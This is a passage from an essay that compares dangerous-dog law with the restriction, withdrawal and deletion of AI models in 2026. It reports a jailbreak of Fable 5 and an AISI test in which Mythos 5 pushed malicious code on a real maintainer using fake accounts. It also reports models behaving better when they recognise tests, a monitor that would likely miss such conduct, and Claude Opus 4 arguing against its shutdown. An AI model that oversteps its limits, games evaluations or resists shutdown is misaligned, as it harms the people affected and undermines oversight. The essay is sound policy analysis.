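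Courts have traditionally given dogs little weight in this calculation. In Nicchia v. New York (1920), the Supreme Court called property in dogs "of an imperfect or qualified nature" and allowed states to regulate it drastically. Garnett quoted Nicchia against Birgy but accepted that her interest in Bruce was strong.

Mansour v. King County (2006) is more favorable to owners. The county had ordered Peter Mansour to remove his dog from the area or give her up to be killed. The Washington Court of Appeals reversed the order. It held that the county had to prove both that the violation had occurred and that its chosen remedy was justified, by at least a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). Mansour had also lacked adequate notice of the alleged violation and had been unable to subpoena witnesses and records.

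California's code provides most of these protections. The owner receives the petition and gets a hearing between five and ten working days later. The finding must rest on a preponderance of the evidence, and the owner then has five days to ask for a new hearing before a judge. Officers served Birgy in person nine working days before the March hearing. She complained that technical problems kept two of her witnesses from joining it, and that it was unclear whether she received all 89 pages of evidence. The new hearing in April gave her a chance to fix such problems. Garnett found that Birgy had not shown that the county broke its own rules or that its procedure was constitutionally inadequate.

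However, only five weeks passed between the county's petition and the final judgment. In Burbank, an appeal over a dog called Conan lasted from August to December 2024, according to the city's timeline, and the trial took more than one day. Unlike the British Act, California's code also doesn't automatically delay an order while an appeal is pending. A fast procedure spares a dog months in a kennel, but it leaves little time to find a sanctuary and have it inspected.

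### The offers to take Bruce

Bolton wrote in July that the county's animal services director, Esteban Rodriguez, had rejected three homes for Bruce: the Santa Paula centre, Dogtown Ranch, and West Coast Cane Corso Rescue, in a remote part of northern California. Bolton's letters give no reasons for the refusals. In its public statement the day before the killing, the county spoke only in general terms about balancing compassion with public safety.

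The most detailed plan came from James Crosby (2026), a former police officer who researches canine aggression at Harvard. He accepted that Bruce had seriously injured people but blamed poor training and management. Hanna Thompson, who runs the Cane Corso rescue, had agreed to keep Bruce for life. Bruce would never leave her facility, and she could not pass him on to anyone. If she or her heirs could no longer keep him safely, he would go back to Ventura County for immediate destruction. She was willing to sign a contract with these terms, which would have amounted to a contingent destruction order.

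The plan had weaknesses. Crosby relied on the case history and a long conversation with Thompson, and did not describe examining Bruce or visiting the facility. He also argued that Bruce's escape would pose little risk, because the nearest large population was on a well-guarded air force base and the dog could not get back to Ventura County. Neither fact would have protected people living or working near the facility.

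Supporters also relied on Bruce's behaviour in the shelter, where staff called him "a model citizen in his kennel". In a letter to the county's outside lawyer, Bolton listed months of observations in which Bruce was calm and never tried to bite, even when visitors fed him by hand. This is useful evidence that a stable kennel suited him, but weak evidence of how he would behave in public, because he had bitten strangers who walked past him and was now behind a kennel door. The county also declined to handle him because a court had found him vicious.

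Bolton's stronger point was that the county had just given the Santa Paula centre two other dogs, Thor and Phoenix, which its own staff had described as aggressive and unsafe to handle. Thor had bitten an officer's hand. The centre had to assess and train the dogs, accept the risk and cover the county's liability, so the county already had a way to transfer a difficult dog under conditions. But Bolton's letter mentions no court finding against either dog and no injury like the ones Bruce caused. After April, the county would probably also have needed the Superior Court to change its order before releasing Bruce.

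### The case for killing Bruce

The county's concern about public safety was well founded. Bruce had seriously injured three people in 21 months, one of them a child, and all three were only walking past. He was tied up during one of the attacks, so ordinary restraint had not been enough. He was quarantined twice, and each time his owners did not prevent the next bite. Officials also cannot assume that restrictions will work the second time. In a case reported by CBS News, a city restricted a dangerous dog instead of killing it. A later hearing found that the owner had not complied and that the dog had bitten a police officer.

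A sanctuary reduces the danger but has to keep doing so for the rest of the dog's life. Bruce bit three times in about two years, or 1.5 times a year. If the sanctuary's precautions failed 1% of the time, he bit at his old rate whenever they did, and he lived another eight years, the expected number of serious bites would be 0.01 × 1.5 × 8 = 0.12, or roughly a one in nine chance of at least one. The failure rate and lifespan are invented, and Bruce would have met far fewer strangers in a remote place. But the calculation also omits bites to staff and vets while the precautions were working. Thompson could accept that risk for herself, but an employee or a neighbour might not have the same choice.

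Nathan Winograd, who directs a campaign against killing shelter animals, argues that a dog should not be killed if it has a safe place to go. In *Do No Harm*, he compares Bruce's case with one in which California courts refused to enforce a will that required a dog to be killed when its owner died. The comparison is weak because the will's requirement had nothing to do with protecting the public.

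The rescuers had a better argument in the code, which attributes attacks to owners' failure to confine and control their dogs. The hearing officer had already banned Birgy from keeping a dog, so Bruce would need a new keeper if he lived. A change of keeper saved Yosser in England, but Bruce had hurt people much more badly than Yosser had, and a court that examined Thompson's facility might reasonably have refused to send him there. Even so, the county should have given its reasons for rejecting her offer, so that a judge could test them while Bruce was still alive.

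## AI models restricted and withdrawn in 2026

Ventura County killed the dog Bruce under a law written for vicious dogs. The United States has no equivalent law for AI models, so officials used export controls in June 2026 when they decided that two models threatened national security. Anthropic, which made both, withdrew them the same day and restored them on 1 July.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement that grew out of this episode a de facto licensing system. No statute requires an American company to get permission before releasing a model, but Anthropic and OpenAI both had to wait for permission that summer. By mid-October the administration had not published its framework for these decisions, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

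Withdrawing a model is much milder than killing a dog. Anthropic kept the weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, and could restore access at any time. But someone still had to decide how dangerous the models were and what would make them safe enough to release again.

### The June withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes this caution to Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

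Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign person access to them anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

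The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The insurance condition for XL Bullies caused a similar problem once the only insurer withdrew. A restriction that looks narrow can amount to a ban if those who must comply have no way to do so.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter also gave no specific details of the national security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a wider worry in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

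Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

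If that is right, Fable 5 added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government did not publish a competing account. The government had not released the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined the letter's legal basis.

### What brought the models back

Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It now blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. However, the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

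Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

Nobody outside the negotiations can tell which of these steps the government required. Bove (2026), in Fortune, reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. A contingent destruction order lists what the dog's owner must do, but another AI company that wanted to avoid Anthropic's trouble would have to guess what the government required.

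On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic did not mention any court in its two statements. It complied with the order at once, called it a misunderstanding and negotiated. The company was already fighting the Defense Department in court over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

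A lawsuit might have had a good argument, because an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggests that the export regulations fit the case poorly. One theory treats letting a foreigner use a model as an export of what the model might produce, but those outputs do not exist yet, and the agency that runs export controls had said that potential access of this kind is not a release. Officials might instead have added the models to the list of controlled items, but that was also unlikely to work, because in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. The settlement restored the models in less than three weeks, which a lawsuit might not have done, but it meant that no court ruled on whether the government had the power to restrict them.

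### GPT-5.6: a limited first release

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, OpenAI also said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. News outlets reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

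No order forced OpenAI to wait. Conner argued in an earlier Center for American Progress article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the treatment of Anthropic had worked as an implicit threat. He had no direct evidence of OpenAI's motives, but the preview came exactly two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and a company in its position would have had good reason to agree to wait. No judge considered the case, just as none considered the cases of the XL Bullies that owners in Kent gave up.

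Limiting a model before release has an advantage over recalling it afterwards. OpenAI's customers waited twelve days for a new model, while Anthropic's lost one they had already started using.

### Measures short of deletion

Companies and governments now use several measures short of destroying a model. The first four in the table are forms of restricted deployment, in which the model keeps running but only for some people or uses, or with added safeguards.

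| Measure | What it does | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | Blocks dangerous requests while the model stays available | Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Monitoring | Helps the company find misuse and stop it | Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days |
| Limited access | Lets only approved users run the model | Mythos 5 in Project Glasswing; the GPT-5.6 preview |
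| Licence requirement | Makes the company get permission before giving certain people access | The letter of 12 June |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model out of use while the company keeps the weights | Both Anthropic models after the letter |

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. Someone who gets round the classifier in a small way will probably reach only material inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic puts the Amazon jailbreak and all the others reported by the end of June in this minor category. Muzzling a friendly dog is a similar precaution, except that the safety margin inconveniences programmers with harmless questions.

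European law sets out similar measures more openly. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to try milder measures first, but it may act only where that is "necessary and appropriate".

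Article 93 also allows something like a contingent order. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open talks with the company. If the company promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. The American settlement followed the same broad pattern, but the public does not know which of Anthropic's promises, if any, are binding.

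### Who decides?

In the dog cases a court makes the final decision, even in Multnomah County, where an official decides first. Babcock complained that Multnomah's officials acted as police, prosecutor and judge, though their decisions could be appealed at two levels. With Fable 5, the Commerce Department judged the danger, imposed the restriction, negotiated the remedy and decided when the remedy was sufficient.

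Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published just after the order, pointed out that officials had used no formal test or agreed threshold of danger. It called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The dispute with the Defense Department made this worse because, without published reasons, observers could not tell whether officials were worried about the model or punishing the company. Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same for legitimate reasons.

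The best argument for letting officials make the first decision is that they can act quickly. A serious jailbreak could spread within hours, and a judge new to the subject would need time to understand the evidence. Under dog law, officers can seize an animal in urgent cases before the case is argued. In New York, the judge must then hold a hearing within five days. Anthropic's models were unavailable for more than two weeks without a hearing.

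Both Conner and Anthropic would let the government act against a dangerous model, and they disagree with the administration mainly about procedure. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

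### Who must prove danger or safety?

In practice, Anthropic bore the burden of proof in June. The models stayed restricted until officials were satisfied, and officials did not have to prove anything first. A dog's keeper in England bears a similar burden after the dog has injured someone, but knows what the dog did and when. Anthropic had to answer a concern that the letter did not describe, about a model that was not known to have harmed anyone.

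Anthropic has since proposed putting the burden of proof on the government. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government would have to convince a judge in Washington, DC, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

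Independent evaluators would supply much of the evidence. They would register with the Commerce Department, examine companies and their models periodically, and report any imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Experts in dog cases often work for one side too, and courts accept their reports but check the reasoning. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may still be reluctant to report a client.

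On Anthropic's account, the June order would have clearly failed this test, because a flaw that weaker models could find does not create an imminent risk of disaster. But the draft might also protect models that should be restricted. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a one in twenty chance of enabling a $100 billion cyberattack in the next year. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times the threshold, yet a judge could reasonably hold that an attack that will probably never happen is not imminent. Under the English test, a court considers whether a dog "would" be a danger, and the danger need not be imminent.

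Safety advocates raised much the same objection. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He called the draft much weaker than its main rival, the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite the part of the draft about which state laws the bill would override. That revision would not change the burden of proof.

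The government would also struggle to meet this burden because the developer knows the model best. In Parsonage, the Court of Appeal expected the keeper to produce the evidence for much the same reason. But English law puts that burden on a keeper only after an injury or when the dog is of a prohibited type. An AI law could similarly require the government to prove its case against an ordinary new model, and the developer to prove safety once the model has caused serious harm. The difficulty is that a model's first serious harm could be far worse than a dog bite.

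### With its safeguards or without?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so they raise the question from Dawson unusually clearly. If only the underlying model mattered, access to both should have been the same. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners, so it clearly took the safeguards into account.

The Commerce Department also seems to have taken safeguards into account. The Amazon report mattered because it showed that the safeguards could fail, and the controls ended after Anthropic had improved them. Similarly, in Lightning's case, the Crown Court considered both what his conditions would achieve and how they had failed before.

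Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities usually turn the safeguards off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did so in July 2026 when it gave several models a practice hacking task on a simulated network. It also left them connected to the internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers use such permissive conditions to find out what a model can do, including how someone might misuse it for cyberattacks.

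In 10 of the 122 runs, models went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs, which leaves one in the 79 runs by all the other models. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

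These figures do not show how often Fable 5 would do the same with its safeguards on. They may be more relevant to Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports AISI's point that the test did not reflect the model's commercial use, but adds that Mythos 5 ships without Fable 5's classifiers. The main safeguard for Mythos 5 is the selection of who can use it, and even careful users might not notice a model exceeding its instructions during a long task.

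Any model is still worth testing with its safeguards off, because only that test can measure the danger when they fail. The risk formula used for Lightning uses both that danger and the danger while the conditions hold.

### Judging a model's temperament

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

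With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all sixteen additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked after giving similar answers, though the result partly depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

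A model's answers about right and wrong are weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. Courts treat a keeper's description of a dog in the same way. Parsonage described Rocco as friendly to everyone, but the judges looked at what Rocco had done.

A model's conduct in a test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks, and the researchers thought this might be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training contributed to the improvement in newer models, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were being careful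 because they had recognised a test.

Consider a hypothetical model that misbehaves in 20% of tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises one test in ten, testers will see it misbehave in 18% of runs. If its successor recognises nine in ten, they will see misbehaviour in only 2% of runs, even though the successor is just as dangerous in ordinary use.

Real models may be nothing like this, but they are recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects Anthropic's own figures. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where it treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. They found such cases in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the newest. The post criticises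 Anthropic for not estimating how far, or in which direction, this changes the models' behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell from the figures how much of the good behaviour to discount.

Dog assessors have a milder version of this problem. Forsyth could not recreate the excitement of the escape when she examined Snoop and Millie, but the dogs did not know that a court would read her report, so they had no reason to behave better. A clean test result should therefore count for less with a model than with a dog, though a bad result keeps most of its value. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated, because Mythos 5 also wrongly described real people as simulated.

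### What follows a breach?

Under Doyle, a broken condition leads to a new decision, and a dog will not usually be destroyed for a trivial, accidental or momentary failure. There was no such allowance for Fable 5. One reported bypass, of a kind Anthropic considered minor, was followed by an order that removed everyone's access to the model. Anthropic objected that applying this standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases, since no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

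Anthropic's answer is a scale for deciding how serious a jailbreak is, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

1. How much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little skill and effort an attacker needs to make use of it.
4. How easily other people could find the technique.

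The Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion and probably low on the second. It might score quite high on the third, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The June proposal did not include a method for combining the scores. If officials added them up, an easy technique that achieves nothing could look moderately serious. Officials should consider the first criterion before the others, because how easily someone can obtain a technique hardly matters if it is useless.

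Someone also has to apply the scale. Anthropic proposes to use it to decide its own response, starting work on countermeasures immediately in the worst cases. That is sensible for a company, but it leaves Anthropic to judge how serious its own case is. Merseyside Police did not let Doyle decide whether walking Eddie without a muzzle was serious.

The July incident had quite different consequences, although Mythos 5 had acted against real people. AISI is not a regulator and could not order a withdrawal. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and has since worked on better monitoring and tighter network controls. Its cyber tests no longer leave internet access on by default. These changes make another incident during testing less likely, but do not affect how customers use the model. AISI and Anthropic also agreed to share the records with METR, an independent organisation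 that evaluates AI systems, for a separate review.

Breaches are at least easier to find than in dog law, where police discovered Doyle's breach because they happened to be passing. AI companies keep written records of what their models do in tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

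Even complete records can mislead a reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. One was that the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for an AI assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have one too. Anthropic's automatic monitor would probably have missed similar conduct in one of the company's own incidents, because the reasoning in the transcript made the actions look permissible.

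## Deleting an AI model or storing its weights

Deleting a model means destroying every copy of its weights that the holder controls, and it is the closest equivalent to an immediate destruction order. If Anthropic had deleted the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June instead of withdrawing the models, it would have had to train a new model to replace them.

A company can also store the weights securely and let nobody run the model. A court has no equivalent option for a dog, because a confined dog still needs food, space and people to look after it, and it can still bite them. A stored model does nothing, and its holder can restore or delete it later. The main danger is that somebody will steal the weights.

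### Models that companies had to delete

The best-known deletion orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. They were part of settlements with companies, mostly over the misuse of people's data.

Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo app called Ever. According to the FTC (2021), it turned on face recognition automatically for most users, who could not turn it off. The company told some customers that closing their accounts would permanently delete their photos, but the FTC found that it was still keeping the photos in 2019. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that Everalbum used photos from the app to develop face recognition technology, which it marketed to businesses under another name. Under its settlement with the FTC, Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and all the models and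 algorithms it had built from users' photos and videos.

In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their personal information without their parents' permission. They had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* explains that the remedy stops companies from benefiting later from data they should not have collected. The remedy may not have destroyed any model in this case. *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that the FTC had not accused Kurbo of training an algorithm on the data.

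The 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is more like a dangerous dog case because the technology had harmed people. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Its staff recorded thousands of false matches, according to *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, by the privacy group EPIC. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, enforced standards for image quality, trained its staff properly or considered whether mistakes would fall more heavily on some races or on one sex.

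The FTC (2023) required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. It also banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, much as a court disqualifies a dog's keeper. The ban probably protected shoppers more than the deletion did, because without it Rite Aid could have bought another system and used it just as carelessly.

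Even in Rite Aid's case, the deletion clause depended on where the pictures came from. It covered algorithms built from Rite Aid's images, even accurate ones, but not an inaccurate algorithm that a supplier had built from other pictures. These settlements are therefore weak precedents for deleting a model because it is dangerous. If a model trained entirely on lawful data could help someone make a weapon, the FTC would still lack the grounds it had against Everalbum.

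In *Remedies for Robots*, a 2019 law review article, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey suggested that courts may need a "robot death penalty" to stop a particular machine from repeating certain kinds of bad behaviour. They did not expect the threat of it to deter robots, because a penalty affects a robot's behaviour only if its program accounts for that penalty.

A machine may learn the wrong lesson from being switched off. Lemley and Casey described engineers who were training a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned to fly out of the circle as a way to get to the middle.

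If shutting down a machine does not deter it, the justification must be that the shutdown protects people, as with destroying a dangerous dog. Withdrawing a model from use already stops it from repeating what it did. Deleting it adds protection only if someone might otherwise run it again when they should not.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model that it has released publicly or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use and records any preferences the model expresses, but it does not promise to act on them.

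Anthropic gave several reasons, including that some users value a particular old model even when newer ones are more capable, and that researchers need old models for comparison. Anthropic also thinks models may have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though this is speculative.

The remaining reason is safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred to do this by ethical means, but behaved worse when the test left it no ethical option. Anthropic hopes that handling retirement in a way models find less worrying will make them less likely to resist it.

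The promise has no stated exception for dangerous models, but it does not cover models that Anthropic neither releases nor uses much. If Anthropic shelved a model because it did badly in safety tests, the promise might not cover it, even though it might be the most dangerous model the company had. The promise also does not name anyone to take over the weights if Anthropic closes.

Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 and which was the first model retired under the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and others can request access for their own software. Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for its essays, in response to the model's request for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models,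 because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. Storing the weights alone is cheap. In *Model deprecations*, a page for customers, Anthropic repeats its promise to preserve them and says it hopes to make past models public again.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights, and said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it was more than any other AI company had done. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom wrote in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic should not have made the promise. He imagined a model that had been in use for some time before anyone discovered it could help build biological weapons. If the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights might be reckless, because someone could steal them, or the model or a related AI could copy them out.

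Haggstrom also rejected Anthropic's safety reason, arguing that if a company has to adopt a policy because an AI might otherwise turn dangerous, it should not have built that AI. That principle is sound for future models but does not help with existing ones. The promise also has a practical justification. If developers deleted every model they found to be dangerous, a model that tried to avoid deletion would have a reason to hide what it could do. Some models can already recognise tests, so developers should avoid giving them that reason where possible.

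### Deletion in developers' safety policies

When Anthropic promised to keep its models, its own safety policy contained a promise to delete some of them. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, covered models that needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide at once. Anthropic would first try temporary measures, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If these did not reduce the risk enough, the next step depended on the problem:

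- If Anthropic could not prevent misuse of the model, it would withdraw it and put a less capable model in its place until the safeguards were ready.
- If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would delete them.

The rule on theft was close to a contingent destruction order with secure housing as its only condition. Like Flack, it put conditions before destruction. But the company would have judged its own compliance, and no outsider could have enforced the deletion.

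Anthropic's two promises could have conflicted for almost four months, until the company rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. If it had released a model and then found that it could not secure the weights, one promise would have required it to keep them and the other to delete them. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no rule on deleting weights. The strongest steps it describes are delaying or pausing the development and deployment of models.

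The new policy explains the general retreat from firm commitments by arguing that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who led the rewriting, adds that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The argument about competition would apply to deleting a company's best model, since that could set the company back even more than a pause. It is much weaker for an old model the company no longer sells.

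Deletion was already rare in developers' policies on dangerous models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the commitments of twelve developers in December 2025, and only Anthropic's rules on halting mentioned deleting weights. OpenAI would halt development of a model with the most dangerous capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, Microsoft would pause both development and deployment, and Amazon would not deploy the model.

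Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, sets higher security levels for more dangerous models and likewise does not include deletion as a last resort. Developers often revise these documents, but after Anthropic's change it is hard to find one that plans for deletion. That leaves a gap, because pausing development does not make existing weights harder to steal.

### What people might owe a dangerous model

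A dog can suffer, even though the law treats it as property. Whether an AI model has any interests of its own is much less certain. Some philosophers think people should take the possibility that it does seriously, even when the model is dangerous.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2022) proposes storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later. Ideally, developers would save the full state of each running copy when it stops, as well as the weights. The paper suggests that it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the budget on this.

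They also thought that people might owe compensation if, to protect the public, they restrict a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended). Preserving the system lets people deal with the danger now and with what they owe it later, when they know more and have better defences. If they deleted it, they could not correct a mistake about its moral status.

In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) argued that many safety measures, including confinement, deception, surveillance and killing, would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans or animals. They found a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI systems and treating those systems well, and called for measures that do both where possible. Storage is a good candidate because it stops the model from doing harm without destroying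 it.

Storage may still do little for the model itself if nobody ever runs it again. The model benefits only if there is a real chance that it will be run again, which depends on whether anyone is working on the safeguards it needs. Fable 5 got an improved classifier within three weeks, but a company has less reason to do such work for an obsolete model.

Sceptics think the question does not arise for current models. In a discussion of Anthropic's promise that Mowshowitz published, one sceptic described them as "a stateless bag of floating point numbers" that companies clone and kill a billion times a day. A reader replied that some people with brain damage cannot form new memories either. The reply shows that a lack of lasting memory does not settle whether something has interests, but it is not evidence that models have experiences, which is what most sceptics doubt.

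The sceptic's point about clones is a problem for anyone who compares deletion to killing. If ending one running copy is killing, then a killing happens every time a conversation ends, and keeping the weights does not prevent it. If ending a copy is not killing, deleting the weights may not be either, although it rules out future copies. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to save each copy's state avoids this problem, but Anthropic's promise covers only the weights and the records of its interviews.

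A developer can justify storing a harmless model without settling whether it has moral status, because storage is so cheap that even a small chance of a moral mistake may be worth avoiding. Haggstrom, who opposed Anthropic's promise, agreed that some precaution about AI welfare was sensible. Storing a dangerous model also puts other people at risk, because the weights could be stolen. The more harm a thief could do with the weights, the stronger the evidence of moral status would have to be to justify keeping them.

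### How deletion differs from killing a dog

Killing a dog ends the danger it poses, but deleting a model may not, because copies can remain in backup systems, on cloud providers' computers and in the laboratories of outside testers. The FTC could make Rite Aid tell third parties to delete their copies, but if one had refused or forgotten, a copy of the algorithm would have remained. It is also very hard to prove that nobody has kept a copy, whereas a vet can confirm that a dog is dead.

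If a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, a deletion order can do almost nothing. A developer that controls every copy still has the training data and methods, and could build a similar model. Deleting Mythos 5 would not stop Anthropic from using what it learned from building the model, and the company has since released a successor.

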